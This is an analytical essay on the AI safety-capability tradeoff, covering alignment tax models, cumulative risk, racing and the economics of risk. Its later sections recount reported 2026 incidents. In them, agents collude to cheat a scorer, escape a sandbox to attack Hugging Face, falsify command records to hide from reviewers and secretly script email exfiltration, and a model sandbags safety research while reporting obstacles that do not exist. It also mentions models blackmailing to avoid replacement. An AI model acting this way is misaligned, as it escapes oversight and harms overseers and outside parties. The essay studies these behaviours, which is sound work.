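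### What the scores leave out

Most of the safety scores so far measure how a model responds when a person asks for something harmful. Carlsmith's Safety is about AIs that seek power without anyone asking them to. A model could refuse every request for a weapon and still resist being shut down. The Hugging Face attack is a milder example of this difference. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' refusals, but no refusal rate measures how likely agents are to leave their test environment and attack a real company.

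The incident also shows how capability scores can mislead. Kumari reports that the agents were looking for other ways to get the test's answers. If they had found the answers undetected, they would have scored as well as agents that solved the problems.

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in only 0.1% of tests. If its successor misbehaves just as often in real tasks but recognises 99% of tests, they will see 0.01%, which looks like a tenfold improvement in safety. More capable models may well be better at recognising tests, so this error could make the tradeoff between safety and capability seem to disappear.

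Training on past failures can also make later safety tests harder to interpret. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. That is a sensible precaution, but if the model then does well on a similar simulation, it might only have learned how to behave in that situation. Testers would need scenarios that differ from the training in ways the model could not anticipate.

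Safety scores can also rise because models become more capable. If a test requires a model to spot the danger in a cleverly worded request, a model that understands language better will score higher, whether or not anyone has worked on its safety. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

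Comparisons between companies' models are particularly hard to interpret for this reason. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models, found that the three safest all reason before they answer, and cites this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. But those three models also differ from the others in many other ways, including how much safety training their developers gave them. Huang and colleagues compared versions of the same model and found that reasoning training nearly quadrupled the rate of harmful answers. Their result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning training by itself, at least when the training includes no added safety examples.

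### What researchers can plot today

Researchers can plot a single open model's accuracy against its harmful answers to see whether a new training method beats the old ones, as Mou and Niu and their colleagues did. The resulting frontier applies to that model, those tests and the methods they tried. A company with access to its own traffic can plot compute use, refusals and its testers' success rate for one narrow danger, as Anthropic did.

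OpenAI's completion rates indicate how much usefulness is lost at each level of access, but placing access restrictions on the frontier also requires a measure of safety. That would require an estimate of how many attacks the refusals prevent, accounting for those that attackers would carry out with an open model anyway.

The risk of losing control is much harder to measure. Researchers can count how often an agent exceeds its instructions in a simulation, which is a closer measure of that risk than a refusal rate. But to show that serious failures occur in fewer than one in a million tasks, they would need about three million tests without a failure, and the agent would have to be unable to tell any of those tests from real use.

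## Can the tradeoff be managed as AI becomes more capable?

The alignment tax is the performance and computing power given up to make a model safe. Researchers have measured it only in existing models, and it may change as AI improves. A classifier that adds 1% to one model's computing needs might fail completely on its successor, while a training method that greatly reduces performance today might barely affect it in later models. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) accounts for this by treating the tax as a function of capability.

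His model applies to any dangerous technology. For each level of capability, C, people must reach some level of safety, S, to avert the danger. In what he calls a once-and-done problem, S stops rising when somebody finds a solution. For example, fire-resistant materials also work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. In an ongoing problem, S keeps rising with C. Computer security is like this, because advances in computing keep giving attackers new ways in. Most problems are a mixture of the two. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, solve their problem but always add a small overhead. Even in computer security, many individual flaws have permanent fixes.

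Cotton-Barratt measures capability (C) and safety (S) by how much money or researcher time people have spent on each. The safety tax is total safety spending as a percentage of total capability spending. These invented figures illustrate how much safety spending three different problems might require.

| Capability spending so far | Problem with a solution | Problem that needs permanent management | Problem with a peak |
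|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.1 billion (10%) | $0.01 billion (1%) |
| $10 billion | $2 billion (20%) | $1 billion (10%) | $1 billion (10%) |
| $100 billion | $5 billion (5%) | $10 billion (10%) | $200 billion (200%) |
| $1,000 billion | $5 billion (0.5%) | $100 billion (10%) | $300 billion (30%) |
| $10,000 billion | $5 billion (0.05%) | $1,000 billion (10%) | $500 billion (5%) |

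If a safety problem is solved, its tax falls to almost nothing, which never happens if the problem has to be managed permanently. Choosing between the two aims of safety research therefore depends on predicting how the tax will change as capability spending grows, and early measurements are a poor guide to that. Of the three problems, the one that people are about to solve has the highest tax after $10 billion of capability spending, and the one that will soon need $200 billion looks the same as the one that never changes.

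If the tax will fall to nothing, it makes sense to do the safety research early and, if necessary, wait for it, since people would have to wait only once. If the tax will stay at 10%, waiting achieves much less, and the main question is whether companies and governments will keep accepting the tax for as long as they use the technology. An irreducible tax of the kind Young describes would never fall to zero, but Carlsmith could still call the problem solved if the tax was small enough to preserve the main benefits.

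A peak in the safety tax is harder to prepare for. People who easily paid a 10% tax could still fail if safety suddenly required twice as much spending as capability. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and where the tax finally settles. He expects most dangerous technologies to have a peak. A weak technology needs little protection, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because people already know everything important about it. In between, people have to pay for safety research as well as precautions.

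In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. He thinks AI at about the human level would struggle to build an independent base of power, and that by the time AI is vastly superhuman, researchers and earlier AIs will have worked out much of the theory of making it safe. Between those stages, AI may speed up capability research more than safety research, since progress in capability is easier to measure. If it sped up safety research more, the peak would be lower. He isn't very confident about this, and he doesn't estimate how high the peak would be.

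The model can also represent degrees of safety, with a separate curve for each level of acceptable risk. When people understand a danger well, these curves lie close together, and a little more spending makes the technology much safer. For AI, they probably lie far apart. A 10% tax might be ample or far too little, and researchers might not find out which until they had paid it.

### When small steps give no warning

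Managing a tradeoff one step at a time works best if each new system resembles the last. The threshold objection is that one step may be completely different. Nearly every AI below some level of capability is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once AIs pass that level, few may be safe. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks problems are especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then act in many more ways, including ways that deceive people.

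Suppose an AI needs a capability score of 82 to seize control of a country's computer systems, and half of all AIs built by current methods would do so if they could. A developer who raises the score from 60 to 80 one point at a time will see no catastrophe at any of the 20 steps, so a chart of capability against actual disasters will show a 20-point gain with no loss of safety. At 82, the chance of disaster is 50%. The developer could not have learned this from the earlier steps, because neither an AI that wanted power nor one that didn't would have caused a disaster below 82.

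However, this developer counted only catastrophes. If half its AIs wanted to seize control, some of those at 70 would probably have tried and failed, or written down their plans where somebody could read them. The objection is therefore strongest if dangerous intentions stay hidden until an AI can act on them. That could happen if an AI understood that an early attempt would fail and chose to wait, or if the intentions themselves appeared only at higher capability. It could also happen if developers skipped the capability levels at which failed attempts would have given a warning.

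Smaller jumps in capability and better tests of what AIs would do if they could might therefore help developers see a sudden threshold coming, but they can't rule out a hidden one. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, a threshold is a very steep rise in the required safety tax, and he points out that nearly all additional work might then have to go into safety for a while.

### Small risks add up

Permanent management also has to deal with cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over many years or many uses. If the risk is *r* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Even a risk of 1% a year leaves only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through a century. The table compares this with three other cases.

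| Annual risk | Chance of no catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Always 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 5% in the first decade, halving every decade | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 1% in the first decade, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe can never be greater than the sum of the yearly risks. If the yearly risk is 1% for the first ten years and then halves every decade, the first decade adds 10 percentage points to the sum, the second adds 5, the third adds 2.5, and so on, so the sum never exceeds 20%. The chance of a catastrophe ever happening is then about 18%. If the yearly risk stays constant, however small it is, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe becomes certain in the long run.

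Managing the tradeoff permanently therefore requires the risk to fall over time, but it doesn't have to be zero now. The first few decades still matter a great deal. Half of that 20-point sum comes from the first ten years, and starting with a risk of 5% instead of 1% cuts the chance of success from 82% to 36%, even though the risk falls at the same rate.

"Forever" is also a very demanding standard. If the risk were 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually, but people would have about an 87% chance of getting through the first million years without one.

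An annual rate is a poor description of a risk that comes only once, and building the first superintelligent AI may pose that kind of risk. If building it carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and every later year carried a risk of one in 100,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years would be about 89%, and nearly all the danger would come from that first step. People who want to solve alignment first often have this kind of risk in mind, and dividing it into equal annual shares would hide their concern.

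### Will the risk fall?

Permanent management would have to reach what the philosopher Toby Ord calls existential security. In his book *The Precipice*, he defines this as a state in which existential risk, the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential, is low and stays low, counting risks from all sources. *What is existential security*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his example of a risk of 1% in the first century that falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These risks add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is slightly more than 90%. Ord compares this to a strict risk budget that humanity has to spread over its whole future.

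He thinks the risk could keep falling without ever-growing effort, since an institution that manages one danger well can also manage later ones, and people may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. According to the summary, a steady risk would also be good enough if it were extremely small. At one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

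In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that existential risk will fall. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. But future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. To expect it to fall, they need a reason to think people will learn to control it, and Thorstad finds the usual reasons weak.

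One of these is that humanity will become wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that uniting the world would not reduce the risk nearly enough. A government that went from representing 5% of the world's people to representing everyone would have 20 times as many people to protect, but he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because additional goods matter less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas the main worries are about technologies such as AI. He also objects that the model assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, when in practice each country would prefer to let others pay. The first objection may not be fatal, since a richer society would have reason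 to buy more safety even if new technology caused all the risk. The second is more serious, because the danger from AI depends on what people actually do.

Thorstad also calculates how little is at stake in each century if the risk never falls. With a constant risk of 20% a century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk completely would raise that to five. With a constant risk of 2%, it would raise the average from 49 to 50. The gain in both cases is one century, which would still matter enormously to the people who lived in it. But unless the risk falls, safety work can only postpone a catastrophe.

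Thorstad shows that the case for a falling risk is thin, but he doesn't show that the risk will stay high. He also explicitly leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period. That argument is central here because Carlsmith values a solution to alignment mostly for the safe, superintelligent help it would give with making the next generation of AI safe. If Carlsmith is right, solving alignment at one level of capability could make the risk fall afterwards. People who expect to manage the tradeoff indefinitely without such help need another reason to expect the risk to fall.

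### Rare failures and many uses

The annual risk of an AI disaster depends on how often the AI fails and how often people use it. If an AI causes a disaster once in a million uses, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% after a million uses and more than 99.99% after ten million. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion uses, the failure rate must be less than about one in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 billion tests without a failure.

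Growth in AI use makes the target harder to meet. If the number of uses doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in a decade, so developers would have to make each use about 2,000 times safer to halve the annual risk by the end of it. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks companies need to make AI "millions of times safer" to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

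Developers can reach very low failure rates by combining safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same action only once in a billion. If one trick defeats all three, the rate goes back to one in 1,000. Copies of a single model share weaknesses, so using more copies to check each other may add much less protection than using safeguards whose mistakes are unrelated.

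Most uses of AI can't cause a catastrophe, however, so a developer might need to pay a high safety tax on only a few of them. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, suggests reserving expensive, very safe agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent cost ten times as much as an ordinary one, using it for 1% of tasks would raise total costs by 9%, whereas using it for everything would raise them by 900%. The saving depends on recognising dangerous tasks in advance, which can be difficult. A hacking exercise inside a sealed test environment may seem unable to harm an outside company, but the agents could escape and do so.

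### Can developers correct mistakes as they go?

Commercial flying became much safer because investigators found out why planes crashed and manufacturers fixed the problems. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks something similar is happening with AI. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he recalls worrying in early 2025 that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, was making models deceptive. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tests, and most of the leading models he discusses would blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

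Anthropic measures such behaviour with an automated audit. One AI invents situations that might tempt a model to misbehave, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges what the model does. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models of six months earlier. Leike says that fairly simple additions to the training data nearly eliminated the kind of misbehaviour that includes the blackmail. He concludes that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve.

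The audit could overstate this progress if models had learned to recognise when they are being tested. Leike reports that when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 more aware of tests, the model became both less aware of them and less misaligned. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that models behave better because they recognise the test, although it comes from the company that made the model.

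Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he argues that getting AI to do what its users intend is "basically happening", though he isn't fully convinced. *Transformer* quotes him as saying that people "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because leading models are expensive, improve slowly during training and have so far advanced smoothly from one model to the next.

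Evan Hubinger, who also leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, but he explains why he is still very worried in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). People can read what today's models do and judge whether it is acceptable, so they can find a fault, correct it and check the result. They can't do this when a model's work is too complicated for anyone to follow. The misaligned models researchers have found so far were also easy to catch because they wrote out their bad intentions in their reasoning and misbehaved in obvious ways.

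Hubinger is most worried about training AI on long projects in the real world, such as running a company. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, and enough of it could produce an AI with long-term goals of its own. That AI would have a reason to behave well during training so that developers would not change its goals. Training that looks only at results would then have nothing to correct. In early 2024 he gave this scenario a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he thinks developers have barely begun the kind of training that would test it.

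Hubinger has become less worried about another danger, that learning to predict text would by itself produce a catastrophically misaligned AI. He used to put the chance of this at 5–10%, but he now puts it at 1–5% because much larger models have shown no sign of it. So he counts past success as evidence when it bears on the danger in question, but he doesn't think success with models people can understand is much evidence about models they can't.

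For those models, developers would need what he calls "one-shotting" alignment, trusting a training method whose results they can't reliably check. They could prepare by deliberately building misaligned models and testing whether their training methods fix them. They could also try to read a model's internal workings, since a more capable model may get better at behaving well during tests without getting better at concealing its internal reasoning.

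Leike accepts much of this. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" and says the problem of aligning superintelligence is unsolved. But he thinks people don't have to solve it directly if they can build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to work on the rest. Researchers could still check its work, since alignment research is their own field. Hubinger likes this plan but warns that the hard problems may arrive before the AI researcher is ready, and that making it trustworthy may require solving some of them first. They disagree largely about whether AI that can do trustworthy alignment research will come before AI that people can no longer check.

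Hubinger replies to Garriga-Alonso that a misaligned model wouldn't need to seize power itself. It could help design a successor that shared its aims and leave seizing power to that successor. People could therefore lose control even if each model were only slightly more capable than the last.

Correction can also leave the worst problems in place. A Redwood Research post written with Westover and Khandelwal argues that if agents keep drifting out of alignment, developers will correct the ones they catch and leave the ones they miss. Suppose that in each round of correction, 1% of the aligned agents become misaligned in a way that no test detects. After 50 rounds, about 40% of all agents will be misaligned, and the tests will detect none of them. The post accepts that developers could prevent this by reducing the drift or by improving their tests quickly enough. Leike's evidence doesn't settle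 whether they are doing so, because an audit can only measure the misbehaviour it detects.

### Evidence from the 2026 incidents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented failure of AI agents so far. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days spent studying the agents at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test of hacking skills. Within four hours they had a way to work out the answer to any task in the test. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would reject answers obtained this way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scoring worked.

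The incident supports Leike and Garriga-Alonso in several ways. Humanity survived it, and Hugging Face reported limited damage. Investigators could read the agents' written reasons for joining the attack, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. In its technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI says the tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when models run with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. It also says an automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These possible remedies are useful, but OpenAI tested the review system on an attack it already knew about, and running a hundred times as many agents could cancel out a hundredfold improvement in each.

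Developers can learn from early failures only if they notice them and act. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. The attack on Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, but according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until July 19. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

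These delays don't support the threshold objection, since there were warnings for weeks. They show that a warning can be available without changing what a company does. They also count against part of Cotton-Barratt's case for a later peak, because he expected AI companies to watch for AIs operating secretly inside them. Greenblatt reports that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

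The attack also shows how safeguards can fail together. OpenAI had put the 1,200 agents in separate environments, but once they could share discoveries, it would have been badly wrong to calculate their risks as independent. Some agents ended their own tasks early to gather information for the group. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The examples they saw were easily recognisable tests of the method, but a more careful agent could use it to hide real misconduct from reviewers.

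Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, which might then influence how the company trains later models. "Halfway" is a subjective judgement, and the later steps are far more speculative than the first. She makes a stronger point about evidence. These agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, so a similar group that did try might not leave such a clear warning.

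In September, OpenAI published reports on six more incidents, which Forlini (2026) describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. California's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These counts can't be used to tell whether agents are becoming less safe, because people are using more agents and companies are disclosing more of what goes wrong.

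One case is more informative than the totals because an attempt to make the model safer may have caused it. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on November 18 that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour came from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads. If so, correcting one fault introduced another, and developers can't assume that each round of corrections leaves fewer faults than the last.

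The finding most relevant to Leike's plan appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), which quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed that the model was abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then gave it matched programming tasks labelled as either safety research or capability research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden requirements under the safety label and about 16% under the capability label. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not behaved this way.

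Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, says there is no evidence that Astra was following a strategy. He suggests that it treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. This is plausible because safety research often involves asking a model to deceive or misbehave. But Leike's plan depends on AI doing good safety research, and Astra would slow that research down whatever the cause.

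People did catch the problem, as Leike would hope, but partly because the gap was large. A test with about 500 requirements of each kind would usually detect a fall from 16% to 10%, if the results were independent. Detecting a fall from 16% to 15% would take about 40 times as many requirements.

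## Who chooses between safety and capability, and how does competition affect the choice?

Even with perfect tests, someone would have to choose a point on the tradeoff frontier. The point chosen depends on who chooses, what they value and what they stand to lose.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones weighs faster economic growth against a chance of human extinction. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% but carries a small risk of killing everyone. People decide how many years to use it, and if they survive, they keep the standard of living they have reached when they stop.

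Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × *v* is less than *g*, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so *v* is roughly 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the expected loss from another year of AI is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so people should go ahead. A 2% risk raises the loss to 12%, so they should never start.

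As people get richer, *v* rises, because extra consumption matters less to them compared with staying alive. At a risk of 1%, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* rises very slowly. If γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's, so *v* reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer.

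| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. In his second model, he avoids this guess by asking how large a single, immediate risk of extinction people should accept to have AI at all.

| Curvature (γ) | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
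|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited consumption adds little when γ is 2 or 3, because the value of a year of life then has an upper limit. With γ at 2, people in the United States are already at six sevenths of that limit. Adding years of life has no such limit on its value. Jones assumes that AI could cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and make a far larger risk acceptable.

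Since economists usually take γ to be above 1, the case for a large gamble depends almost entirely on medicine. It also depends on people having no other way to get the medicine. If they could halve the death rate without this AI, for instance by using narrower systems, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 would fall from 29% to about 4%.

Jones points out that poor people gain more from growth than rich people do, so they might reasonably accept more risk. His model leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, which Houlden (2024) adds in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden reported that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

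### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligent medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

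That figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, which Bostrom uses as a medium rate, the cutoff falls to about 44%. If they don't discount but superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the cutoff is 33%.

Bostrom spends most of the paper on when to launch. Safety research lowers the risk of launching while people wait, but under his assumptions, about 2.5% of them die each year. With a 20% risk, waiting a year raises the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch only if it lowers the risk by slightly more than two percentage points. If research halved the risk every year, people should wait two or three years, but if it lowered the risk only from 20% to 19.8%, they shouldn't wait at all. The longest waits are best when research progresses slowly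 but still fast enough to justify waiting.

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once researchers have the finished system to study. For many settings of his model, people should therefore reach that point quickly and then pause for some months, or a few years, before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. That reading is fair to the advice to move quickly but not to the advice to pause. A bigger difficulty is that the pause requires somebody able to hold back a finished system while competitors catch up.

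### Counting future generations

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the analysis that counts future generations and warns that a full answer would need more than his models include. Longtermists, who think the long-run future matters enormously because most people may not have been born yet, would give priority to the analysis that counts future generations. Extinction would prevent all those later lives, whereas a delay would harm future people very little.

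Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, and safe superintelligence would double the value of each year. A delay that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worthwhile even if it lasted roughly 20,000 years. Bostrom notes that he made a similar argument for long delays in 2003. But this result depends on humanity having a long future. If extinction risk from other causes stayed at 20% a century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, humanity would last only about four more centuries on average, and the same reduction would justify a delay of about eight years.

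Jones finds that giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls to zero as the discount rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in his example. Part of the reason is that he holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a variant with the same number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%. Both figures compare having AI now with never having it. A longtermist would nearly always prefer to wait a century for the longer lives if waiting lowered the risk.

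### Risks that nobody agreed to

Jones and Bostrom both assume that a large enough benefit can outweigh a chance of extinction. Some people think that certain losses should not be traded for any benefit. Taken literally, this would mean choosing the safest system on the frontier however little it could do. In the four-system example, people would have to choose A over B even if B were a thousand times more capable and only a hundredth of a point less safe. A more practical version sets a minimum safety score. A minimum of 88 would rule out D but still let people choose between A and B. People could hardly decide where to set the minimum, though, without considering what they would give up.

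Lack of consent is a stronger objection to Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A patient decides for herself, but a developer who launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would have refused. An online critic points out that, by Bostrom's arithmetic, it would also be worth killing 97% of people to give the other 3% 1,400 years each. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but nearly everyone would think the killing monstrous. Jones raises a related problem with his own model, in which the death of 10% of the population is no better than a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk than he calculates.

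Bostrom would reply that people also die if we refuse AI. A dying patient who wants to risk a launch hasn't agreed to a ban, and if everyone could veto both launching and waiting, neither would be permissible. Consent therefore can't require everyone to agree. Still, launching and waiting are not equivalent. Most people think killing somebody is worse than failing to save them, which is why a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas if we wait, we can still launch next year, though too late for those who die in the meantime.

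People's interests also differ. Bostrom says that old, ill or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. A reply in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts that people also care about things his calculation omits, such as their children's happiness or the survival of the world. People may want to wait longer for their children's sake or hurry for the sake of their elderly parents. An average over the population can't settle such disagreements, and a single company has no obvious right to settle them for everyone else.

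### When the developer bears little of the loss

Developers make many of the choices between safety and capability, but other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a faster release gains a developer $10 million but causes the world an expected loss of $100 million, of which the developer bears $1 million. The developer comes out $9 million ahead, while the world, including the developer, is $90 million worse off. A $5 million precaution that prevented $80 million of the expected loss would leave the world $75 million better off, but it would save the developer only $0.8 million, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Better measurements wouldn't change that decision, because the developer already knows these figures.

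Competition can make holding back a release seem pointless. If a rival would make the same release a month later, the first developer gives up $10 million by waiting, and the world still loses $100 million. Each company can truthfully say this about the other and use it to justify releasing first.

Governments reason in a similar way about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of cognitive work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the US government's AI Action Plan: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The paper describes this outlook as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better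 if neither races than if both do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong because they leave out most of the danger to the winner. Racing makes it more likely that AI escapes human control, and it might provoke a rival into starting a war before it loses the race. Suppose these dangers reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. A country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. It should still race if it is sure that its rival will, because 1 is more than 0. The outcome then depends on what each country expects the other to do, so a country that announces it will race may cause a rival that would have held back to race too.

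### How races reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

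A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the level of safety and *e* is the level of enmity. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* if there are *n* teams. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this is more than 1, the teams choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore mean less safety. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2.

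| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut safety to stay ahead. This finding may not hold in general. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that public information is usually less dangerous than private information, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less. The exception is a race in which a small lead makes victory much more likely. The harmful effect of enmity is easier to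 believe, since it doesn't depend on what the teams know about each other.

### Spending safety on capability

The teams in that model all build the same thing and choose only how carefully to build it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets competitors choose how powerful a technology to use. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. At any time, a state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most capable version gives the state its best chance of winning but the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

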